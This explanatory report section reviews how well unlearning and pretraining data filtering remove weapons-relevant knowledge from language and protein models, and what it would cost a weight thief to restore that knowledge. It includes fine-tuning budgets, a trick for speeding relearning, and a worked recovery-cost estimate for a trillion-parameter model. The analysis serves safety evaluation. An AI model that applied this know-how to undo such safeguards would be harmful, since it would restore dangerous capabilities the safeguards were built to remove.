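The evidence that the method works is weaker for weapons knowledge than for Korean or arithmetic. Lee and colleagues tested it on WMDP with a two-billion-parameter model and a mild setting, with α at 0.25 and no added noise. It made the knowledge harder to recover after unlearning with either entropy maximisation or RMU, but MMLU accuracy was 4.88% lower on average, and several rival methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to recovery and usefulness. Lee and colleagues attribute this to too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original pretraining data, and they expect a large company to do better. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it at the scale of a commercial model.

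The student also learns any dangerous material that remains in the teacher's outputs, and lacks any useful ability that the unlearning destroyed. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU produced a worse teacher than entropy maximisation, and its student was less robust. The developer must also delete the original model and the unlearned teacher or guard them against states, because both still contain the knowledge. At best, the student is as resistant as a model that never saw the dangerous material, and a thief can still try to teach it that material.

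## Filtering weapons knowledge out of the training data

Filtering avoids leaving suppressed knowledge in the model because the developer never trains the model on the material. But the developer has to decide what to remove before pretraining begins, and cannot fully check the choice until pretraining ends. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that filtering lowers scores on tests of sensitive knowledge with little visible damage to general ability. How much sensitive knowledge it would remove from a leading commercial model is far less certain, because the studies that report model sizes used much smaller models.

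### How a filter works

Pretraining data runs to hundreds of millions of documents, too many for experts to read, so programs have to sort them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step filtering pipeline in unusual detail. The researchers worked mainly at EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, and the UK AI Security Institute. They started from the biology papers that Li and colleagues had collected for the WMDP benchmark, about 24,000 on topics close to weapons work and 66,000 on general biology.

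1. A language model reads some 15,000 of the weapons-related papers and lists their technical terms, then goes through the list again and keeps the terms it judges relevant to biological risk. The researchers also drop terms that are too common in general biology. This leaves a blocklist of 6,178 terms.
2. A simple text search looks for these terms in every document. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. About 92% of the web documents passed in this way.
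3. A classifier, here a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and gives each a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge. The pipeline drops documents that score above a chosen threshold.
4. Other documents fill the gap, so that the filtered model trains on as much text as an unfiltered one. For part of the data, the researchers picked replacements that the blocklist had flagged and the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science about the same.

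The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training because the text search handles most documents and needs very little computing power.

Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, but usually lowers precision, the share of removed documents that are dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105, so the filter removed any document that the classifier gave more than about a 1% chance of being relevant. This removed about 5% of the documents in the second, more scientific stage of their training data, compared with 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

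A developer can also skip the classifier and drop everything the blocklist flags. On labelled test documents, the blocklist alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set. Over a third of the documents in the broader test set were relevant. Relevant documents are presumably much rarer on the open web, and the blocklist contains a word as general as "bioinformatics", so most of what it removes there is probably harmless.

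The classifier helps, but a random sample of the documents it removed included a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting source code. It also included ordinary medical texts, such as a review of whether infections play a role in Crohn's disease and an article on combining antibiotics. For a developer that sells its model to hospitals and drug companies, losing the medical texts matters more than losing the news stories.

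### Anthropic's experiment

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reported a test at Anthropic of filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways of identifying harmful documents. The method that needed the least computation searched for the names of dangerous things. Another used a "canary" model specialised in harmful text, and flagged any document that this model predicted much better than an ordinary model did. A third used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples to classify documents, and a fourth used the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules.

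Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they asked a language model to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on this artificial test set, with an F1 score of 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the entire pretraining corpus would have cost too much, so they scanned it with the small model. In one variant, Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked the documents the small model had flagged.

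The variant with the better judge failed, as the model pretrained on its output did slightly better on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect this happened because real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones in the test set. A developer could therefore pick the wrong filter based on a good classifier score, and discover the mistake only after pretraining a model on the filtered data. Pretraining a small model to check the filter is affordable, but the developer would then have to assume that the result holds for the large one.

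The small classifier worked better on its own. Chen and colleagues pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data, and gave them questions from WMDP. At their chosen threshold, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and they describe this as a 33% reduction. The calculation subtracts the 25% that a model would score by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

Filtering reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about one-third. This is a fair way to express the result, but the absolute drop was 2.9 questions in every hundred. If each model knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, the unfiltered model knew about 12 answers in a hundred and the filtered model about 8. Each score also has a margin of 0.4 points, so the reduction in the advantage over guessing could be anywhere from about 25% to 41%.

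The experiment's main weakness is that the unfiltered model had little weapons knowledge. It shows that a filter can remove a third of a small amount of knowledge, but it provides little evidence about a model that would otherwise answer most of the questions correctly. The filter also targeted material on nuclear and radiological weapons, but its effect on that knowledge is unknown because WMDP has no questions about those weapons.

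At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, chemistry and biology, mathematics, code or prose. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance on chemistry and biology fell the most.

### Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

O'Brien and colleagues gave filtering a harder test by using models that would otherwise learn more biology. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text (a token is a word or part of one), then on 50 billion more tokens that included many scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. They chose this second mixture partly to raise the unfiltered model's biology score, so that filtering would have some knowledge to remove. The unfiltered model scored 52.8% on the WMDP biology questions.

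O'Brien and colleagues also found that this score overstated the model's knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on these questions. Three other language models correctly answered 405 of the questions, almost a third, when shown only the four answer options. They therefore built two stricter tests. One drops those 405 questions. The other hides the options so that the model cannot compare them, and checks which of the four answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question.

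| Filter | Multiple choice, giveaway questions removed | Options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone in both stages | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist in the first stage, blocklist and classifier in the second | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier in both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

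By Anthropic's measure, filtering removed between 42% and 50% of the model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice test, and at least 84% of it when the options were hidden. So the filtered models lost almost all of their advantage without the options, but still beat chance by nine or ten points with them. They may be using clues in the options that survived the clean-up, or they may have some real knowledge left. O'Brien and colleagues checked whether the filtered model was just less used to multiple-choice tests by training the filtered and unfiltered models on about 99,000 harmless practice questions. Both improved by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between the two.

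The choice of filter made little difference to any of these scores. Using the classifier in both stages let more harmless science through than using the blocklist alone and did about as well on the biology tests, so a developer who wants to keep as much medicine and biology as possible would probably prefer it.

General ability stayed about the same, although these tests could have missed some damage. The unfiltered model scored 44.9% on MMLU, while the original Llama 3 model scored 64% in Che and colleagues' experiments, so the unfiltered model had few advanced skills for filtering to harm. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap heavily with the weapons-related questions. A filtered model would be expected to lose the most in those two subjects, which matter a great deal to vaccine researchers.

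O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, the unlearning method that had kept models most fluent in Che and colleagues' tests. Circuit breaking, applied to the unfiltered model, did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the options were hidden. Neither harmed general ability much. Circuit breaking was the stronger defence when a prompt contained 16 example questions with answers, while filtering was stronger on average against specially optimised strings of text. Filtering therefore offers little extra protection against a company's own customers, but the filtered models resisted fine-tuning far longer. Combining the two methods protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone.

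O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the weapons-related papers with plausible errors, then added the results to a model's filtered training data. This worked less well than filtering alone and often raised the model's score on the biology tests, perhaps because text resembling advanced biology made the model better at guessing.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing technical knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. Studies that filtered out toxic or other harmful text sometimes produced models that were easier to talk into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that rudeness, or willingness to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on specific facts, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, so removing those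 documents can remove the knowledge. Filtering therefore looks more promising for facts about pathogens than for broader scientific skill, much of which may come from documents that no weapons filter would flag.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because a single page can contain both harmless and unwanted material. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the knowledge to remove and biology and other subjects as the knowledge to keep.

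Whole documents were a poor unit for filtering in their data. Only about 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens. A document-level classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering by document therefore removed a lot of non-medical text and still left medical passages in the documents it kept.

Labelling individual tokens takes more work. Rathi and Radford first used an existing tool that breaks a language model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of the topic, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". This method was too slow to run on the entire corpus, so they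 used the labels to train a small classifier of 224 million parameters, which labelled the rest with less computation.

A flagged token can be filtered in two ways. In loss masking, the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a blank symbol in the input, which is more thorough but breaks up sentences. In tests on models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

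Rathi and Radford then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After further training on question formats, the largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and roughly matched the unfiltered model on questions outside medicine and biology. Token filtering lowered biology scores slightly. On consumer health questions, models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. For example, when asked how to tell a cold from COVID-19, the model trained with token removal said that a cold is a lack of heat.

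Token removal also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. After the same brief training to refuse medical questions and answer others, it refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusing is simple for a model with token removal because it only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. A filtered model can therefore still learn to refuse questions about the removed subject instead of answering them with nonsense.

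### What the 7,000-fold figure means

Rathi and Radford's best-known result is that token removal caused a 7,000-fold slowdown on medicine in their largest model. This means the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one 7,000th of the computing power. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30-fold. To calculate these figures, they measured each model's loss on medical articles, which is how badly it predicts their text. They plotted the loss of their unfiltered models against the computing power used to train them, then used the plot to estimate how much computing power an unfiltered model would have needed to match each filtered model's loss.

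The 7,000-fold gap in computing power does not mean that the model knows 7,000 times less about medicine, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. If every tenfold increase in computing power cut the loss by 10%, for example, a 7,000-fold gap would mean a loss about 50% higher. The gap also doesn't measure what a thief would have to spend, because fine-tuning an existing model is a different task from pretraining a new one. Rathi and Radford tested fine-tuning separately.

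The 7,000 figure is also uncertain. Training text grew in proportion to model size, so the computing power for a training run grew roughly with the square of the model's size. The smallest model would then have used about one 900th of the computing power of the largest. An unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th would be smaller than any in the series, so the figure seems to come from extending the curve past the models that were measured. The gap between 30 and 7,000 is so wide that token removal almost certainly worked much better than document filtering, but a developer shouldn't plan around the 7,000.

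### Why the gap grows with scale

Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. In this range of sizes, the loss of an unfiltered model on medical text follows a curve of the form A·C^(−a), where C is the computing power and a says how quickly the loss falls. The filtered models follow B·C^(−b), with b smaller than a. Setting the two losses equal gives the slowdown:

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/a) · C^(1 − b/a)

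Because b is smaller than a, the exponent on C is positive, so the slowdown grows with computing power. If b were half of a, using 100 times the computing power would make the slowdown ten times as large.

This is probably because larger models train on more text. In an unfiltered corpus, that includes more medical text to learn from. A filtered model gets more of everything except medicine, so it can learn about medicine only from the passages the filter missed and from what biology or everyday writing implies about it.

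This is good news for developers of large models, but it concerns the gap between two models of the same size, while a capability threshold concerns what the filtered model can do. Because b is smaller than a but still above zero, the filtered models also got better at medicine as they grew. A filtered frontier model could be far worse at weapons science than its unfiltered counterpart and still cross a threshold. To rule that out, a developer would need to measure the filtered model itself or know how its remaining ability grows with scale.

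There are other reasons to be cautious about frontier models. Rathi and Radford stopped at 1.8 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues tested only one size, 6.9 billion. Medicine also takes up a large share of the text. Weapons-related material is much rarer, and its curve may look different.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through the filter, or from a few that a user supplies. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri and Duchi (2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text and found that large, well-trained models can extract useful information even from very noisy data. They didn't study dangerous knowledge, but a model that learns well from poor data may also learn more from the small amount of dangerous text that a safety filter misses.

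Labelling the data is also harder for a frontier developer than it was in the small experiments. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to use. Its classifier may recognise a paper on a known pathogen but miss harmless-looking passages that would help a much stronger model work out something new.

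### Missed and mislabelled documents

Every filter misses some relevant documents. If a million of the 410 million web documents in the *Deep Ignorance* corpus were relevant, a filter that caught 98% of them would leave 20,000 in the training data. O'Brien and colleagues didn't measure how many documents their filter missed in the corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They infer from their models' low test scores that the filter caught most of the relevant documents.

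Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering. Their best classifier already disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens. They flipped more labels at random and trained new models on data filtered using these labels. The first small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less and less. This suggests that the last few points of classifier accuracy matter a lot. Real errors are also less evenly spread than random ones. A classifier trained on English papers, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, may miss a whole body of material in another language.

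One remedy is to filter far more aggressively. Rathi and Radford lowered the threshold until the filter removed up to half of all tokens. This removes nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of other text, but a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. So with enough computing power, even a poor classifier can make a good filter. But general performance fell as the filter became more aggressive. A frontier developer competing for a lead of a few months would find that hard to accept, particularly if it is already short of good training data.

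Imprecise labels weakened filtering less than starting late did. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents filtered nearly as well as those trained on token labels. But when models read unfiltered text for the first 40% of training, filtering the rest had about a tenth of the effect of filtering from the start. So a company can't save money by filtering only the final, more specialised part of its data.

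Removing every unsafe example from the training data may not prevent unsafe output in some fields. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators on data from which a classifier had removed all the unsafe pictures it could find, and the models still produced some unsafe images. Rebuilding the data under stricter definitions of "safe" did not solve the problem. Image generators may assemble unsafe pictures from harmless parts, such as bodies and weapons that each appear in innocent photographs. Language models may be less able to do this with precise scientific facts, which they have to learn from some source.

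In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with unlearning. They pretrained models on a filtered corpus and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained them to do worse on medical text. At one billion parameters, a model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained with filtering alone. The trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping ordinary knowledge improved as the models grew. These are again small models with medicine standing in for weapons, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at commercial scale. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) also left open whether filtering becomes more effective with size in models trained on protein sequences instead of text.

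## What it costs a weight thief to restore filtered knowledge

A thief who steals a filtered model can use ordinary fine-tuning to teach it the missing weapons science. In the published experiments on filtered models, all of them small, the computing cost between almost nothing and a couple of hundred dollars. Whether filtering protects a stolen commercial model depends on how that cost grows with model size and on what a thief needs besides computing.

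### Tamper resistance as a cost

Tamper resistance is how much data, compute and skill someone who holds a model's weights needs to restore a removed ability. The data is text that teaches the missing subject, and the compute is the chips and hours that fine-tuning takes. The skills needed are setting up the training and knowing enough biology to tell whether the result is any good.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, put the idea in mathematical form. Take an attack A, which is a particular way of fine-tuning the model, and a target ε for the model's loss on the forbidden subject. The attack's hitting time τ(A) is the number of training updates it needs to bring the loss down to ε. In simplified notation, the model's tamper resistance is then

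R = min τ(A), over every attack A open to the thief.

Researchers can try only some of these attacks, so the resistance they measure is an upper limit on R. R also depends on the thief, because one with more money, people or data has more attacks to choose from, which can lower the minimum but not raise it.

An amateur might have one rented chip, public data and little idea why a training run went wrong. A state has computing centres, engineers who train models for a living, biologists who can judge the answers, and months to spend. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but only a strong attacker can steal weights from a company with ASL-3 security, so most people holding stolen weights will find fine-tuning easy. On RAND's scale, the operations that SL4 security should stop cost up to $10 million, and another $100 for fine-tuning won't deter an attacker who spends that much.

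Most researchers who measure tamper resistance have open-weight models in mind, where stopping amateurs matters a great deal. It would also matter somewhat if a state stole the weights and its copy leaked to criminals or terrorists before the state had restored the knowledge.

### Recovery in filtered language models

O'Brien and colleagues ran the longest of these tests. They fine-tuned their 6.9-billion-parameter models on the weapons-related biology papers they had used to build the filter. Each run took 10,000 steps and covered about 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning throughout these runs, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

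They also fine-tuned the models on encyclopedia text unrelated to biology. The filtered models' biology scores did not change, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is good evidence that the knowledge was absent from the filtered models, not just suppressed.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They read O'Brien and colleagues as reporting that four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours in total on two H200 chips, so a single full run would take close to 10 chip-hours, or $50 at $5 per chip-hour. If each run took 17 hours instead, it would use 34 chip-hours and cost $170, which is near the $200 in the forum post on tamper resistance mentioned earlier.

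Both figures assume that the thief already has suitable data and that 10,000 steps are enough. O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resisting after 10,000 steps, while Maiwald and colleagues describe that many steps as enough to recover the lost performance. But O'Brien and colleagues make only modest claims about the absolute number, pointing out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the code, chips and expertise to run thousands more for very little extra money.

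Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their medically filtered models on medical articles until the models predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. Their headline result, that filtering is ten times more robust than RMU, the unlearning method published with WMDP, applies to their strongest filter, token removal. In the 1.8-billion-parameter models, token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning text to undo as RMU did. Loss masking took three times as much, and filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, took only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage, and the difference probably comes from the two studies' different subjects, baselines and measures of success. A developer should therefore not rely on either multiple for a different model.

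Glarou and Jaggi give the amounts in tokens, both for models that lost medical knowledge through filtering and for models that lost it through the pair's own method of suppressing medical text during pretraining.

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
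| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens of medical articles, about the length of a novel, undid document filtering in the largest model. Suppression raised the amount needed perhaps twentyfold, to 0.01% of the text used in pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these amounts are small and that every method they tried could be undone with this much text or less.

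Their totals are about 3,000 times smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because the performance targets differ. A one-billion-parameter model does not know much medicine even without filtering, and a filtered model can probably learn to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered one largely by picking up their vocabulary and style. Matching an unfiltered model on difficult virology questions takes more than that. The target for a commercial model would be much higher than either.

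### A challenge to the *Deep Ignorance* result

Rosati and colleagues tested the models O'Brien and colleagues released, and concluded that the measured resistance was an artefact. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on WMDP biology questions for 293 updates, three times each. A preparatory change to the filtered model's weights took little compute and left all its answers the same, but made it learn much faster.

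| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, after the preparatory change | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The artefact claim goes further than these numbers support. On the training questions the gap closed, but a model can raise that score by memorising answers. On the held-back questions the gap shrank from about 15 points to 6, and the remaining difference could be real or chance, because there were only three runs and their scores varied by several points. The test also ran for about 3% as many steps as the original attack. Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to these runs and this budget, and accept that filtering can still be useful. Even so, the result undermines the 10,000-step figure, because O'Brien and colleagues measured it against one style of attack and a slightly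 cleverer attacker did noticeably better.

Their paper also has a theoretical argument, which bears on Deeb and Roger's standard that the weights should reveal nothing about a removed fact. Rosati and colleagues show that a model can meet such a standard and still relearn at once. Their example is a model with a single weight a, which receives an input x of either −1 or +1 and outputs a·x. The right answer is x itself. With a = 0 the model always outputs 0, so nothing about it reveals the answer. The loss is

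L = ½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model is perfect. It learned this quickly because the input already contained everything the task required. Something similar may hold for a filtered language model, which has learned general biology, chemistry and how to read a scientific paper. It may hold no trace of the removed subject and still be well prepared to learn it.

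### Filtered biological models

Some AI models are trained on protein or DNA sequences instead of prose. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein or designing new proteins. Their developers usually publish the weights, so filtering has to hold up against anyone who downloads the model and tries to restore what was filtered out.

Evo 2, a DNA model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Its developers reported that this made the model much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins.

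Maiwald and colleagues cite an experiment by Black and colleagues, who fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes that its developers had excluded from training. This improved some of its dual-use abilities, which could serve either medicine or weapons work. But there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare against, so nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also uses Evo 2 because of the deliberate exclusion. It fine-tunes the seven-billion-parameter version on viral sequences and tests how well the model can model those sequences, predict the effects of mutations and predict virulence before and after.

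Maiwald and colleagues pretrained both filtered and unfiltered models themselves, so that they could compare the two. Their team included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, where other researchers had worked on *Deep Ignorance*. They used the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models that learn by filling in hidden parts of protein sequences, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Every model trained on the same amount of data, about 315 billion tokens from some 49 million sequences.

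The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the sequences. Narrower ones removed all viral proteins (0.9%), those from viruses that infect eukaryotes (0.3%), or only those from viruses that infect humans (0.1%). Maiwald and colleagues then compared the models on three tasks:

- **Filling in hidden parts of a sequence.** Filtered models did worse on viral proteins at every size. On other proteins the difference was close to zero.
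- **Predicting the effects of mutations.** The score is a rank correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. Filtering lowered it on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. At smaller sizes the change was not statistically significant.
- **Predicting which parts of a folded protein touch.** At 3 billion parameters, precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on others.

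Filtering harmed viral abilities more in larger models because unfiltered models improved faster with size. Between the smallest and the largest model, the score on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Scores on non-viral proteins rose by about the same amount in both cases.

The loss was also very uneven. In the largest model trained without any viral proteins, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 78% of the damage to sequence prediction. The unfiltered models were best at that family, so filtering could remove the most there. On influenza's family, mutation scores barely changed. An average across all viruses can therefore hide families where filtering removed almost nothing because the unfiltered model had learned almost nothing about them.

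Maiwald and colleagues next fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed, and recorded when each matched its unfiltered counterpart. The figures below are for sequence prediction, the most expensive ability to restore. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The study gives the operations and the dollar range for the largest model. The other dollar figures and the last column are calculated from its prices and settings.

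| Model size (parameters) | ExaFLOPs to match the unfiltered model | Cost at $4 per chip-hour | Share of pretraining tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 | under 0.05% |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 | 0.08–0.12% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 | 0.29–0.33% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The estimates are ranges because the researchers scored the models only occasionally during fine-tuning. Restoring the ability to predict mutations took less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs at 3 billion parameters. At 650 million parameters, fine-tuning also raised the loss on non-viral proteins by 0.011 to 0.026. This is more than filtering had changed it, but small compared with the gap of 0.36 to 0.44 on viral proteins that fine-tuning closed.

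The study may understate or overstate how hard it is to restore filtered knowledge. The researchers trained one model per setting, used a single design, and stopped pretraining at less than a third of ESM-2's usual length. They suspect that longer training would have made filtering more effective. But they tried only one kind of attack and think others may take fewer resources. They withheld the models, the removed data and the fine-tuning code so that others could not use them to undo filters.

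### Whether recovery gets harder as models grow

Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning text, as a share of their pretraining data, to undo filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found that this share rises with model size and note the contradiction, but the two results are easier to reconcile than they seem.

Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, as developers usually do. Glarou and Jaggi did the same, at about 20 tokens per parameter. As their pretraining text grew ninefold, the fine-tuning text needed to undo document filtering fell from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, so its share of the pretraining text fell roughly twelvefold. Maiwald and colleagues pretrained every model on the same number of tokens, so in their experiment the share can fall only if the amount of fine-tuning text falls.

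Larger models learn more from each example, which reduces the amount of text they need to recover filtered knowledge, but filtering also sets them further behind their unfiltered counterparts, which increases it. In the protein models, the second effect was stronger, at least up to 650 million parameters. Above that size, the evidence is thinner than the study's summary suggests. A 3-billion-parameter model uses about 4.1 times as much computing per token as a 650-million one, so 14 to 24 exaFLOPs at the larger size correspond to between 0.8 and 1.3 billion tokens. That range includes the 0.9 to 1.0 billion needed at the smaller size, so the data do not show whether the text requirement was still growing.

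The cost in money rose in both experiments. Glarou and Jaggi's largest model needed slightly less text than their smallest, but each token took about nine times as much computing, so the total cost rose about sevenfold. A thief would compare that total with the cost of other ways to get a capable model. The cost as a share of pretraining cost is useful mainly for showing how much the thief saves by stealing a model instead of training one.

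### Worked example: a trillion-parameter model

No one has published a recovery experiment on a filtered model of commercial size. The estimates below are arithmetic by extrapolation from the protein study, and they rest on these assumptions:

- The stolen model has 1 trillion parameters, 333 times as many as the largest protein model, and uses all of them for every token. (Many large models use only some, which would lower the cost.)
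- Its developer pretrained it on 15 trillion tokens.
- Chips cost $4 an hour and reach 34% of their peak speed, as in the study.
- Computing per token grows in proportion to the number of parameters.
- Removed weapons knowledge behaves like removed viral proteins. This is the weakest assumption, because text and proteins are very different kinds of data.

The remaining unknown is how much text the larger model needs, and the table shows three possibilities.

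| If the thief needs | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount of text as at 3 billion parameters | $47–79 × 333 | $16,000–26,000 |
| More text, with cost growing as it did from 150 million to 3 billion parameters | About $63 × 333^1.32 | About $135,000 |
| The same share of pretraining text (0.25–0.42%) | 38–62 billion tokens at the assumed prices | $0.7–1.2 million |

The exponent of 1.32 in the second row comes from the midpoints of the measured ranges, 0.365 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters and 19 exaFLOPs at 3 billion. Using the outer ends of those ranges instead gives an exponent of about 1.47 and a cost of around $400,000. Scaling up the *Deep Ignorance* cost of $50 to $170 for 6.9 billion parameters, with the amount of text held fixed, gives $7,000 to $25,000, close to the first row.

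At the same prices, pretraining this model from scratch would cost about $300 million. Even the highest estimate in the table is under half a percent of that, and well within the $10 million that RAND associates with an ordinary operation by a leading cyber power. The computing would probably have to cost tens of millions of dollars to affect a state's decision, which is at least ten times the highest estimate and around a thousand times the lowest. None of the measured trends suggests a cost that high, but they cover only a twentyfold range of sizes and are a poor guide to a model 333 times larger still.

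The third row would also be hard to carry out, because it requires tens of billions of tokens about weapons science, and the papers used in *Deep Ignorance* came to roughly 150 million. The thief would run out of relevant text long before running out of money, and would have to repeat it or train on less.

### Whether the data would be hard to get

O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real bottleneck. Li and colleagues reported spending more than $200,000 on the WMDP questions and accompanying papers, and O'Brien and colleagues infer that good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert time. Actually dangerous material may be even harder to assemble than a harmless stand-in. O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work how much worse the result would be with carelessly collected data.

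This reply is strong in the case of an amateur, for whom the data would cost far more than the computing. A government with a weapons programme already employs people who can choose the right papers, and it can easily afford tens of thousands of dollars. The country in Anthropic's 2025 definition, with a moderately resourced programme and an expert team, is somewhere in between. It could certainly gather the published literature, but it might not be able to judge which parts matter most.

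Secrecy gives the developer limited protection against a state, because a filter mostly removes documents collected from the web or from publishers, and a state can usually get the same documents. Truly secret data was never in the training corpus, so a thief does not need it to undo the filter. A state with its own secret data could also teach the stolen model things the filter never removed. Secrecy would matter mainly for text that the developer held privately or created itself, or that publishers later withdrew.

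When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some viral families, the models mostly got worse at those families but not at the rest, so they seemed to depend on data from each family. Holding back data on a particular pathogen might therefore limit what a model can learn about it. For proteins, though, most of the relevant data is already public, and the researchers' estimates exclude the cost of finding it.

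A thief may also recover part of the ability without any of the removed data. Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed. On viral mutations, this closed 63% of the gap between the filtered model and the unfiltered model without that training. On a separate set of viral measurements, it closed 33%. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

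### Whether a recovered score is a recovered skill

In all of these experiments, recovery means matching an unfiltered model on a test. The unfiltered models were not good enough to help a weapons team, so the results show how easily a filtered model can return to that modest level. Maiwald and colleagues state that no benchmark yet connects scores like theirs to biological risk. The same caution applies to language models' WMDP scores.

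Fine-tuning can also restore a model's performance faster on one measure than on another. Glarou and Jaggi kept fine-tuning their suppressed models well after the models matched an unfiltered model at predicting medical articles. At the end, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models that had only been filtered.

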